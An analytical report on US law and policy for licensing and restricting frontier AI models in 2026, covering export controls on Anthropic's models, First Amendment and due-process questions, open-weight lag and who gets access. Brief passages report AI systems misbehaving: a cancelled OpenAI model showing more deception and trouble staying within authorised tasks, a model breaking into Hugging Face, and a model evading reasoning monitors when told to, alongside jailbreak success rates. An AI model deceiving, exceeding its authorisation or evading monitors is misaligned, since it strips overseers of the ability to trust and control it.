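Courts would probably uphold a licensing law for frontier models if Congress clearly granted the power to license and gave developers a fair procedure. The restrictions of summer 2026 are easier to challenge in court because officials either used an export law written for other purposes or cited no law.

The most detailed study of these questions is a 2025 paper by Mark and Scher, listed on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website as *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025). The institute calls it a starting point because the topic is outside its team's expertise.

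### Does an agency need a new law?

An American agency has only the powers that Congress gives it. Under the *major questions doctrine*, courts expect especially clear words from Congress before they let an agency decide something of great economic or political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Environmental Protection Agency argued that its power to choose the "best system of emission reduction" for coal plants let it push the country towards gas, wind and solar power. The Supreme Court ruled that Congress had not clearly given the agency that power. Two years later, in *Loper Bright*, the Court told judges to stop deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear law.

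Mark and Scher have no doubt that licensing AI would raise a major question, and they find no agency with the power to do it. CAISI's parent body can write voluntary standards but can't punish anyone for ignoring them. The Defense Production Act, which President Biden used for his reporting rules, helps the government obtain supplies for national defence, and they think relying on it to keep a product off the market would be risky. In *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, the Institute for Law & AI is more hopeful about that act and about export rules, but agrees that a robust licensing regime would almost certainly need new legislation.

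The major questions doctrine may be getting weaker. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down President Trump's emergency tariffs by six votes to three in *Learning Resources v. Trump*. He had relied on a law that lets the president "regulate" importation. Three of the six justices in the majority did not join the part of the opinion on major questions, as the edited text in Barnett and Blackman's *Learning Resources* (2026) shows, and The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) concludes that the doctrine now looks more tenuous. This does little to help an agency that wants to license AI without Congress, because those three justices still voted against the president on the ground that the ordinary meaning of the law didn't cover tariffs.

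Courts might apply the major questions doctrine less strictly to export controls because these controls involve foreign affairs. According to *Meltdown in the Major Questions Doctrine*, an article in the California Law Review, Justice Gorsuch suggested that the doctrine may "speak with less force" in that area, while Chief Justice Roberts avoided the question.

Even with a new law, Congress couldn't make the licensing agency independent of the president. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled that the president may fire the heads of regulatory commissions at will, except at the Federal Reserve. Ben Rossen, a commentator quoted in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, says the same rule would apply to a commission that licensed training runs or ordered emergency pauses. Dean Ball thinks this strengthens the case for private auditors, with politicians deciding how safe is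 safe enough and technical bodies working out how to measure it.

Rulemaking can also be slow. For an important new rule, the White House budget office can take 90 days to review the draft, the public usually gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and the budget office can take another 90 days to review the final version. That adds up to 210 to 240 days, not counting the time spent writing. If the agency also wants to send the same questions to ten or more companies, it needs a separate approval that Mark and Scher say can take 208 days, although the steps they list add up to 268. Either process could take longer than the 180 days that the FRONTIER Act allows for writing rules on auditors. Agencies can skip some of these steps in an emergency or when military or foreign affairs are involved, but Mark and Scher sensibly want Congress to write the exemptions into the law.

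### Was the June directive lawful?

In June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter rather than claiming a general power over AI. Such a letter tells a single company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence for certain exports. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown describes applying export controls to AI models and to access to them as unprecedented.

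Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the letter, which Bloomberg published. Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. Yet the letter covered foreigners from every country and contained no explanation of the military use. Commerce also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and that law seems a better fit.

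The harder question is whether Anthropic was exporting anything. The *deemed export* rule, which treats sharing with a foreigner inside the United States as an export, covers only the release of "technology" or source code. A foreign engineer at Anthropic who works directly with the weights probably does receive "technology", but a customer using Fable 5 sees only its answers, not the weights, architecture or code. Commerce has previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and it wrote in 2016 that potential access to technology alone is not a release.

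The government could reply that enough answers amount to a copy of the model, because a foreign laboratory can use them to train a similar one. Anthropic has supported this argument by accusing Alibaba of using almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's outputs, as thezvi recounts. But the deemed export rule leaves out object code, the machine-readable version of a program, even though a patient engineer can reconstruct something like the source code from it. If that possibility doesn't make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of copying a model through its answers should make a chat session one.

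The law professor Alan Rozenshtein was more favourable to the government. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), published three days after the letter, he called the legal authority plausible and the facts murky. He has also suggested that a single output might count as controlled technology if it contains information needed to make a controlled item. That argument might work for an answer that explains how to build a missile part, but it doesn't fit this letter well, because Commerce restricted two whole models and did not identify any such outputs.

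On these arguments, the directive was probably legally sound as applied to foreign employees with access to the weights, but doubtful as applied to customers. An order limited to those employees would not have forced Anthropic to switch off either model.

### The lawsuits so far

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, was a customer whose Canadian developers, working from Canada, lost access to Fable 5. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to set the directive aside and said it would seek an order blocking enforcement in the meantime, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The company argued that Commerce had exceeded the Export Control Reform Act and that Legion had a contractual right to use the model (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) summarises the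 complaint). Canada is not on the list of countries in the military-intelligence rule.

No court is known to have ruled on the suit. Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion filed, which probably made the case moot, leaving a judge nothing to order. Courts sometimes hear a moot case if the government is likely to do the same thing again and each episode ends too quickly to litigate. Eighteen days is short enough, but Legion would also need to show that it could reasonably expect to face such controls again. Congress has also exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from the ordinary procedure for challenging agencies in court, so a challenger has to argue that officials went beyond the act altogether or violated the Constitution.

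Anthropic's own lawsuits concern the Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label, which restricts military purchasing, not who may use a model. In late August a California judge ruled that the label was unlawful retaliation against the company (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). A month later a divided appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*), and Anthropic has asked that court to reconsider. Judges in the same dispute disagreed about how far to trust the government on national security, and they could easily disagree about a restricted model too.

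### The encryption cases

The First Amendment bars the government from abridging freedom of speech. Courts have not settled whether it protects AI models. Both sides of the debate cite lawsuits from the 1990s, when the government treated strong encryption software as a weapon and required a licence to export it.

Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as an academic project. He wanted to publish the source code, the version programmers write and read, along with a paper explaining it. He argued that the licence requirement stopped him from teaching his own work. A federal district court agreed in 1996 that source code is speech, and a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court ruled for him in 1999. The Ninth Circuit then withdrew that opinion so more of its judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules, and the rehearing never produced a decision.

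Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his website. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court also said that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it, and sent the case back to the lower court.

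These cases only partly support the slogan "code is speech." The courts addressed text that people write for other people to read. They didn't decide whether the same protection covers a file that only a machine can use, and the Supreme Court never took up the issue. Later courts have mostly upheld restrictions on software because of what it does, including rules on breaking copy protection and on files for making untraceable guns.

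EFF, a digital-rights group that fought the encryption rules in the 1990s, thinks the precedents still apply. It argues that export controls are especially suspect when officials impose them without clear and fair standards. But it accepts that real cybersecurity risks might eventually justify limited regulation.

### Algorithms, weights and outputs

Mark and Scher expect courts to protect the algorithms used to train and run a model, since engineers write them in a readable language and discuss them much as Bernstein discussed Snuffle. They don't expect courts to protect weights, because nobody reads trillions of numbers to learn what another person thinks. Rozenshtein's *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024) likewise treats weights mainly as instructions to a machine.

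Outputs are more difficult because they look exactly like speech. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* gives the example of a chatbot that picks Paul as the best Beatle, an opinion that the user and everyone at OpenAI may reject. If no human holds that opinion, it is odd to call it communication between humans. The usual answer is that the First Amendment protects listeners as well as speakers. The Supreme Court ruled in 1965 that Americans have a right to receive foreign propaganda by mail, regardless of its authors' rights. Mark and Scher also think a person who uses a model to write something is still speaking, just as a painter whose brush slips is still speaking.

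Another Lawfare essay goes further, arguing that language models are themselves close to "pure speech" because they model expressive activity. If courts accepted this, nearly any licence for a language model would have to meet the strictest constitutional test. Courts seem unlikely to accept it, given that judges have looked at what software does for two decades.

A licensing law's chances in court may depend a good deal on how the model is released. Publishing weights resembles what Bernstein and Junger wanted to do, while selling access through a company's servers looks more like ordinary business. The government's safety argument is strongest for published weights, since nobody can recall them, but the developers' free-speech argument may also be strongest there. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that recent rulings have left the federal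 government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

### What would a licence for speech need?

A *prior restraint* stops speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. An outright ban on publication is almost always unconstitutional. The government lost when it tried to stop the New York Times from printing the Pentagon Papers in 1971. Under one influential version of the test from that case, the government can block publication only if it would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". A ban on publishing AI research would probably face that test.

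Courts are more tolerant of a licensing scheme, provided it has four safeguards:

1. The law sets clear standards for granting or refusing the licence.
2. The official decides promptly.
3. The applicant can go to court.
4. The government has to justify a refusal.

The fourth safeguard is a serious problem for licences modelled on drug approval, which put the burden of proof on the company. Mark and Scher want developers to make a safety case, but they also list the government's burden of proof among the safeguards, without really explaining how the two fit together. A law could require the developer to supply the evidence and the regulator to show why it falls short. If the evidence were unclear, though, the regulator would have to allow the model's release, which is the opposite of how drug licensing works.

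A licence may not need the full set of safeguards if it is *content-neutral*, meaning that it doesn't depend on what is said, although the official would still need adequate standards. There is a good argument that a test of whether a model can break into a computer network is neutral, because it measures what the model does. But testing whether a model will write instructions for a biological weapon requires judging the text, so a court could apply *strict scrutiny* and require the rule to be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest.

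The government can sometimes meet that test. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), a group wanted to teach peaceful dispute resolution to organisations the United States had designated as terrorist. The Supreme Court upheld a ban on that help without requiring proof that the organisations were about to attack America. Mark and Scher think the same reasoning would apply to models that help people make biological weapons. They are less confident that it would apply to the danger of humans losing control of AI, which a judge might find too speculative.

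In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) accepts that nobody knows whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing regime should include First Amendment protections anyway. This is good advice even for someone who thinks the speech argument is weak. The safeguards would add little work for a competent regulator, and without them one unfavourable ruling could strike down the whole system, perhaps just after a dangerous model appeared. They would also protect developers from arbitrary decisions by officials, even if weights turned out not to be speech.

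Sexton's plan, as it stands, would be vulnerable in court because it sets no deadline for the reviewer. The FRONTIER Act is less vulnerable than it first appears, because its exception for constitutional claims would let a developer immediately challenge a provisional order on free-speech grounds.

### Dean Ball's case for litigation

Ball wants to take these questions to court now. In posts that thezvi reproduces, he calls the First Amendment issues the most important legal questions in AI and asks for the best set of facts to show that creating, distributing and *using* frontier AI are protected expression. He admits that national security will make this hard, but points out that the technology is a large *language* model, which should help the argument somewhat.

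He also asks who outside the AI companies could sue. This matters because a developer that depends on the government's goodwill may not want to sue. When Legion sued over Anthropic's models, Anthropic did not join the case and referred reporters to a statement thanking the administration for its partnership.

Ball thinks a successful challenge would rule out arbitrary regulation but not sensible regulation, which is partly why he prefers rules for companies to rules for models. He concedes that the First Amendment would limit the state, possibly even where detailed rules on a model's behaviour would be desirable, but he accepts this as necessary to keep power with the people.

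thezvi thinks courts would avoid such a ruling or the government would work around it. Plenty of things the law already regulates are at least as much like speech as a model is. And if judges did forbid any control over how people use a model, he predicts that officials would try to stop companies from training it in the first place, or keep it away from anyone they couldn't control. Ball's approach doesn't fully escape this. Rules about a company's security or record-keeping raise few speech problems, but an order that stops the company from releasing a model raises the same ones whether the law regulates the company or the model.

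### Secret criteria and due process

The Fifth Amendment requires *due process* before the federal government takes someone's property. This usually means notice, a hearing and an impartial decision-maker. Courts weigh how much the person stands to lose, how likely a mistake is, and how much extra safeguards would burden the government.

To bring a due process claim, a developer must first show that it has a protected interest. Mark and Scher doubt that a company has one in a model it hasn't built, but think a licence holder would have a much better claim. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia could not suspend an uninsured driver's licence after an accident without first considering whether the driver might be at fault. Officials can act before a hearing in an emergency, and the Court has long let cities seize rotten food without holding one first. The June directive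 might qualify as an emergency measure on its first evening, but 18 days of controls are harder to defend if Anthropic never received detailed reasons.

A hearing is much less useful when the criteria are secret. The government may never publish the June order's classified benchmarks, as Forrest (2026) notes in *When Models Are so Capable They Can’t Be Released*. Without them, a company can't show that its model meets the standard. It also can't show that officials treated a competitor more leniently, even though the Constitution forbids singling out one company for no rational reason. Officials could answer that the current review is voluntary and so deprives no one of anything, but a developer under informal pressure would then have no decision to appeal.

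Courts have dealt with classified evidence before. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the president had ordered a Chinese-owned company to give up wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that the company was entitled to see and answer the unclassified evidence, but not the classified material. An AI regulator could follow the same rule. It could also keep its test questions secret, so that developers can't train a model to pass them, while publishing the ability it tests for and the result that counts as a failure.

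### The atomic precedent

The strongest American precedent for secrecy is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Congress revised in 1954. It creates a category called *restricted data*, which covers the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons and the production of their fuel. Such information is "born secret," meaning it is restricted from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. Sharing it with intent to harm the United States is a crime.

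The main test came in 1979, when the magazine The Progressive planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. A federal judge blocked it, reasoning that the use of sufficiently destructive information could end everything, including free speech. Then a newspaper published a letter with much of the same material, and the government dropped the case. No higher court decided whether the judge was right.

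The act fits AI badly in several ways. Someone with a leaked bomb design still needs uranium or plutonium, whereas someone with a model's weights needs only computers, which can be bought or rented. Judges in 1979 also knew exactly what a hydrogen bomb could do, but Mark and Scher wrote in 2025 that AI had not yet demonstrated anything comparable. The models of 2026 gave officials better evidence about cyberattacks, but finding thousands of software flaws is still far from destroying a city. And much of the relevant AI research is already public or belongs to companies in other countries.

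The act also does little to justify secret licensing criteria. Congress defined restricted data in a public law, so a physicist can read which subjects are restricted without learning how to build a bomb. The White House has not published even that level of detail about its framework for AI models.

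## Would restricted release become the rule for every frontier model?

Restricted release probably won't become the rule for every frontier model, if that means keeping whole models from the public. Since August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly sold the public models with safeguards and reserved some of the models' abilities, especially hacking, for vetted customers. Google has held back more, and the Chinese developer Moonshot much less. But vetting customers for the riskiest abilities will probably last, even though no law requires it.

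### Law, institutions and expectation

The June restrictions have set little legal precedent. The export controls on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days, no court appears to have ruled on them, and Congress has passed none of the bills that would let officials stop a release. An official who wanted to restrict another model might persuade its developer by pointing out that export controls worked last time, but that wouldn't show that the controls were lawful.

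The June executive order's classified test, early government access and trusted partners all remain in place after any particular model goes on sale. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned clients in June that voluntary frameworks with broad participation tend to become "de facto standards of care". If the firm is right, a developer that skipped the review might have to explain why to officials, customers and perhaps a court.

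There is already some evidence that restricted release could become the rule. When Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, it voluntarily gave the US government early access and released the model only to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. This closely resembles the procedure in the June order, even though the government had not held up any of Google's models. Outsiders can't tell whether Google was following the secret framework or had reached the same arrangement on its own.

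The companies have also built their own routines. In *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic invites security teams to apply for advanced cyber abilities on several named models "and future models", so it evidently expects to vet users of models it hasn't built yet.

Expectation is the hardest of the three to observe. Here a developer asks for permission because it fears what will happen if it doesn't. Reddy, in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, argues that the incentives coerce developers into participating. Officials help choose the trusted partners, which makes participation commercially valuable. The test is also secret, so a developer can learn whether it is covered only by coming forward. Reddy considers the possibility that a developer could decline without consequence, making the framework irrelevant, but he thinks this unlikely after what happened to Anthropic in June.

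The best evidence for Reddy's view is still OpenAI's handling of GPT-5.6 in June and July. The later evidence is ambiguous. OpenAI delayed its next big model, GPT-6 Astra, for several weeks in the summer and cited its own safety framework as the reason. That may be the full explanation, but a company worried about another directive like the one in June could have done the same.

### Which models would a rule catch?

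A frontier model is usually defined as one that matches or exceeds the best models of its time. A law that restricted frontier models in this sense would always apply to some models, however safe the best ones became. A law could instead set a fixed capability threshold and restrict only the models that reach it. OpenAI's safety framework has such a threshold for cyber abilities, which it rates "critical" if, for example, a model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help.

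Suppose Developer A releases a better model every two months, starting in January. Developer B is three months behind A, Developer C is four months behind and publishes its weights, and Developer D is six months behind. A regulator sets a fixed threshold exactly at the level of A's January model.

| Month | Developers above the fixed line | Model caught by the relative definition |
|---|---|---|
| January | A | A's January model |
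| April | A and B | A's March model |
| May | A, B and C | A's May model |
| July | A, B, C and D | A's July model |

Under the relative definition, A faces a restriction on every new model for as long as it leads. C never faces one, even though from May anyone can download a model with an ability that the regulator thought too dangerous for the public in January. C does cross the fixed line, but by July so does everyone else. If crossing the line meant restricted release, the regulator would have to keep ordinary products off the market or raise the line.

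This drift is already visible in Anthropic's results. On CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% with its safeguards off, while Mythos 5.1, an earlier model that Anthropic restricted, scored 61.7%. A fixed line at the level of Mythos 5.1 would therefore have applied to Opus 5.5, the model Anthropic recommends for most everyday work. Anthropic's verification programme even covers the cyber abilities of Sonnet 5.5, which is smaller than Opus 5.5.

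The requirements a rule imposes above a threshold matter as much as where the threshold is set. GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI judged to be "critical" in cybersecurity. Under the company's framework, that rating required stronger safeguards during development and before release, but it did not require OpenAI to keep the model from the public. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published two days after the company announced the finding, calls Astra the most capable model the company has "ever broadly deployed".

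The June order's threshold for a covered model is classified, so it isn't clear whether the threshold is fixed or rises as frontier models advance. The difference matters to a company planning two or three models ahead.

### How much time does a restriction buy?

A restriction is useful only until people can get the same ability elsewhere. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so the time the best open-weight models take to match the best hosted ones roughly limits how long a restriction is worth keeping.

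*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent estimate of the lag. It counts the days since a publicly available proprietary model first reached each open-weight model's score on a general capability index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December, with no better open-weight model available, the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

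Other estimates are longer. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its own index. *How far behind are open models?*, a post comparing models on 17 benchmarks, finds a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. One plausible explanation is that developers tune their models to tests they can see. This summer, the British government's AISI estimated the lag in hacking at four to seven months.

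Now suppose a developer restricts a model for 180 days from 1 January 2027. If open-weight models are 64 days behind, an equivalent appears on 6 March and the last 116 days of the restriction achieve very little. If the lag is 120 days, the equivalent appears on 1 May and the last 60 days are mostly wasted. If the lag is nine months, the full 180 days are useful. A 30-day restriction buys 30 days in every case. With *R* for the length of the restriction and *L* for the lag, both in days:

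time bought = min(*R*, *L*)

This may be too pessimistic. Some competitors train on the outputs of leading models, and a restricted model gives them less to copy, so a restriction could lengthen the lag. Raschka also measures the lag from a proprietary model's public release. If the developer had already given the model to selected partners for a month, their head start was a month longer than the lag he reports.

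It may also be too optimistic, because a hosted rival can arrive much sooner than an open-weight one. OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on general sale about two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. A regulator also can't use a general index to see when a specific dangerous ability has spread. An October report listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that GLM 5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users had received the updates. This is easier than finding the flaws, because the fix shows an attacker where to look. But Firefox exploits were part of the main evidence of danger when Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April, and less than seven months later some of that ability was available to download.

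### The releases since August

| Release | Who restricted it | What they restricted, and for how long | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | OpenAI | The whole model for what it expected to be days; advanced cyber abilities with no end date | It reached OpenAI's "critical" cyber level |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | OpenAI | The whole model; cancelled | It fell short of OpenAI's safety standards |
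| Gemini 4 Argon, 30 September | Google | The whole model; no date for general access at launch | Misuse by hackers |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, 23 October | Nobody | Hosted access for everyone at once; weights 12 days later | None |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, 28 October | Google | The whole model at launch; length unclear | Presumably the same as for Argon |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, 9 November | Anthropic | Fable 5.2 on sale at once; Mythos 5.2 for verified users only, with no end date | Misuse in cybersecurity and biology |
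| GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 November | Nobody | On sale at once, with stricter cyber safeguards | None |

No public order from the US government lies behind any of these restrictions, though private requests remain possible.

OpenAI has moved steadily away from restricting whole models. It kept GPT-5.6 to a small group for twelve days before getting the government's go-ahead. GPT-6 Astra went first to organisations in its Daybreak programme, with paying users and developers to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra reached ChatGPT Work, the company's coding tool and its API on the same day, according to Rojas's *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (2026). The wait shrank from twelve days to nothing, even though GPT-6 Astra had reached the "critical" level, which GPT-5.6 had not.

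Meanwhile, the limits on what customers can do have grown. OpenAI first gave GPT-6.2 Astra's advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to defenders through a tier called Daybreak Blue. Astra's safeguards may hinder some legitimate security research, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026).

Anthropic has kept the split it introduced in June, and security teams and life scientists can apply for fuller access than the public gets. This is restricted release only in a narrow sense, because most customers get nearly everything on the first day.

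Google's releases are the strongest evidence for the prediction that whole models will stay restricted. *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Google planned to open Argon next to paying API customers and AI Ultra subscribers, but confirmed no general launch date. Four weeks after Argon's launch, Google announced Carbon for selected cybersecurity experts only. *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon Tops Benchmarks, But You Can't Use It* (Park, 2026) cites Ars Technica's view that Carbon was only slightly better than Argon. If so, Google was treating a small update like a new danger, much as a relative definition would. But two launches a month apart can't show whether this is Google's settled policy or caution with its first models at this level.

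OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra instead of restricting its release. The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026) reports that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, told the Wall Street Journal that the model fell short of company standards. Reuters, relaying the Journal in September, mentioned more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. A trusted-partner programme would not have solved this, because choosing trustworthy customers does little about an untrustworthy model. OpenAI had a successor on sale seven weeks after the cancellation.

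Moonshot AI made Kimi K3.1 Pro available to everyone on the day it announced the model and promised to release the full weights by 4 November, according to its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. It released them on time, twelve days after launch, and so gave up control over who could use the model and for what.

### Do restrictions ratchet upward?

The argument that restricted release would become the rule starts with officials' incentives. An official who clears a model that criminals then use to shut down a hospital is easy to blame, while the people who lose out when a safe model is delayed for two months mostly never find out. Each scare also leaves behind a test, an office or a list of partners that makes the next restriction easier to impose.

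Leicht and Phillips-Robins add that officials who lack good tools will use bad ones. If civilian agencies can't assess a new danger, the work falls to the military and the intelligence agencies, which prefer secrecy and central control. Developers may respond by telling the government less. An executive whose next model shows dangerous biological abilities might remember June and hesitate to report them. Officials would then learn of the danger late, with less time to prepare and more reason to panic.

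Some of OpenAI's recent changes fit the idea of a ratchet, although the company made them itself. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company paused some frontier training for two weeks after one of its models broke into Hugging Face, and held back certain larger training runs for longer. It also introduced an alignment test that a model must pass before staff can use it. Restrictions that once applied at release have therefore spread to training and internal use, which American regulation barely covers.

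Competition discourages restricted release. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked above GPT-6 Astra on another Artificial Analysis index about seven weeks after Astra's launch. A developer that holds its best model back for two months risks releasing it when a cheaper rival is already as good.

Amazon's release of Ergo on 1 December is the hardest case to reconcile with the ratchet theory. Raschka's figures suggest that Ergo is about as capable overall as Claude Fable 5 was in June, when the Commerce Department banned foreigners from using Fable 5. Less than six months later, Amazon let anyone in the world download Ergo. The two models may differ considerably in hacking ability, and officials had exempted open-weight models from testing for the time being. Still, if restrictions only ever tightened, Ergo should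 have been much harder to release.

Better safeguards have also let companies relax restrictions on users. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick a model into forbidden cyber help, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic has changed Fable 5's biology filter so that it blocks far fewer harmless questions. But about one in twelve attempts in OpenAI's tests still got past Astra's own refusals, leaving other filters to catch them. OpenAI also found that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling the written reasoning that the company's monitors read, and that it could sometimes evade those monitors when testers told it to. If monitoring keeps getting harder, the case for relying on safeguards instead of restricting users will weaken.

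Developers may loosen their own restrictions too far. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* accuses all three leading developers of weakening or sidestepping their own safety promises over the past two years. ARI is arguing for binding law, so it has a reason to stress these cases, but they are hard to reconcile with a steady tightening of restrictions.

Foreign models make it pointless to restrict an American model for long, which is an argument for releasing it. But they may also lead officials to restrict the foreign models. Leicht and Phillips-Robins can easily imagine a ban on open-weight models developed in the United States, or on running such models on American servers. Such a ban would inconvenience American businesses and do little to stop a criminal with hardware abroad.

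The autumn's releases suggest that restrictions, once imposed, are more likely to stay on particular abilities than on whole models. Restrictions on biological abilities are the most likely to stay, because defenders can't count on a quick fix for a biological threat, as they sometimes can for a software flaw.

### Would an expiry date help?

A *sunset clause* ends a rule on a set date unless somebody renews it. The FRONTIER Act, Sexton's memo and ARI's blueprint all contain one in some form.

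The time by which open-weight models lag the frontier is a sensible basis for deciding how long an order should last. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order and the first final order could together last 135 days. That is longer than Epoch AI's figure for the average lag, about 120 days, and more than twice the 64 days by which Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed at release. A first order of around 60 days, with a new decision at the end, would fit the evidence better.

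Renewal can easily become a formality. American presidents have renewed the national emergency over Iran every year for more than four decades. The FRONTIER Act would make the Secretary show that the danger still exists, but once an equivalent model is available to download, the danger would still exist and the order would do almost nothing to reduce it. The Secretary should instead have to show that the restriction still reduces the danger, using a test of the specific ability rather than a general index.

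A *review clause*, which makes officials reconsider a rule without ending it, suits definitions better than it suits emergency orders. If a fixed line expired, the most dangerous models might face no rule. Officials could instead use a yearly review to move ordinary models into a lighter tier as defences improve, while keeping strict rules for abilities that remain dangerous. For a relative definition, they would need to check whether the newest leading model can do anything worrying that older models can't, because otherwise the law would restrict it merely for being the best.

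Neither kind of clause does much to change the expectation of restricted release, since an informal request has no expiry date. But officials could at least amend the June order, which lets trusted partners keep exclusive access to a model indefinitely, by publishing a limit on that period. Once it ended, the developer could release the model unless an official had issued a written order against it. A company could then cite the limit if officials informally asked it to wait longer.

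## Who would gain and lose access?

Under a restricted release, only a few trusted partners can use a new model at first. In 2026 the clearest winners were about a dozen large American companies. Small hospitals and banks, users abroad and independent researchers mostly depended on what those companies and the developers chose to share.

### Defenders of critical systems

The best evidence on the value of early access comes from Mosk's *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026). He compared 13 large members of Project Glasswing with Chinese technology companies, which Anthropic bars from all its models. Relative to the Chinese companies, the members more than doubled the number of software flaws they disclosed. They also fixed reported flaws as quickly as before.

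It is less clear that this has reduced attacks. Attackers exploited a smaller share of the members' flaws within a month of disclosure, but mostly because the members disclosed so many more. Both before and after the launch, the members disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. Attackers had apparently not yet found the extra flaws, so the benefit may take longer to appear. Mosk also can't see whether users installed the fixes.

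Small organisations benefit indirectly. When Microsoft fixes Windows, a rural hospital gets the fix too, if someone installs it. But the makers of industrial control systems, which run equipment such as pumps and turbines, wanted the model themselves. In May they were annoyed at being left out of the first round of access, according to unnamed people cited in Nextgov/FCW's *Operational technology providers are feeling ‘annoyance’ at exclusion from Anthropic’s Mythos rollout* (2026).

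Anthropic added power, water and healthcare organisations to Glasswing in June. It estimated that, for most of its partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, a standard no county hospital could meet. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers to need the most advanced cyber tools, but Glasswing had about 200 members in June.

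Banks were split in the same way. JPMorganChase was a Glasswing launch partner, while small banks worried about attacks made with a model they couldn't use. ICBA, the community banks' trade group, set up a task force and advisory group with nearly 100 bankers from 39 states and took their concerns to Glasswing members and the White House. Community bankers welcomed the June executive order's promise of help with access, according to American Banker's *Trump's AI order gives small banks access to new AI models*.

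An article in American Banker suggests sending the findings to small banks through FS-ISAC, the financial industry's centre for sharing threat information. This would avoid vetting thousands of banks. However, the risk of a leak rises with each extra recipient of an unfixed flaw.

Access to a model also doesn't provide the money or staff to fix the flaws it finds. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had fixed 75. Many of the reports were recent, but some maintainers had asked the company to slow down. Utilities have a harder job because they can't easily take a water plant offline to update it. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that restricting models draws money and attention away from fixing flaws, and notes that the administration proposed cutting $700 million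 from CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. A small utility with full access to Mythos 5 but nobody to install patches would mostly get a long list of weaknesses it couldn't fix.

### Foreign nationals and allied governments

The June directive cut some of Anthropic's own engineers off from the models they worked on. Two weeks later, the government exempted the company's foreign employees from the Mythos 5 controls, according to Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). Graylin and Rosenwasser's *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (2026) puts the foreign-born share of technical staff at the leading American labs at up to 70%. A ban on foreign nationals would exclude fewer people than that, because the figure includes immigrants who have become American citizens.

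Customers abroad lost Fable 5 without warning and usually had no claim under their contracts. France's president said European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. Froman writes in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* that other countries face a choice between American models they could lose at any time and weaker alternatives, most of them Chinese.

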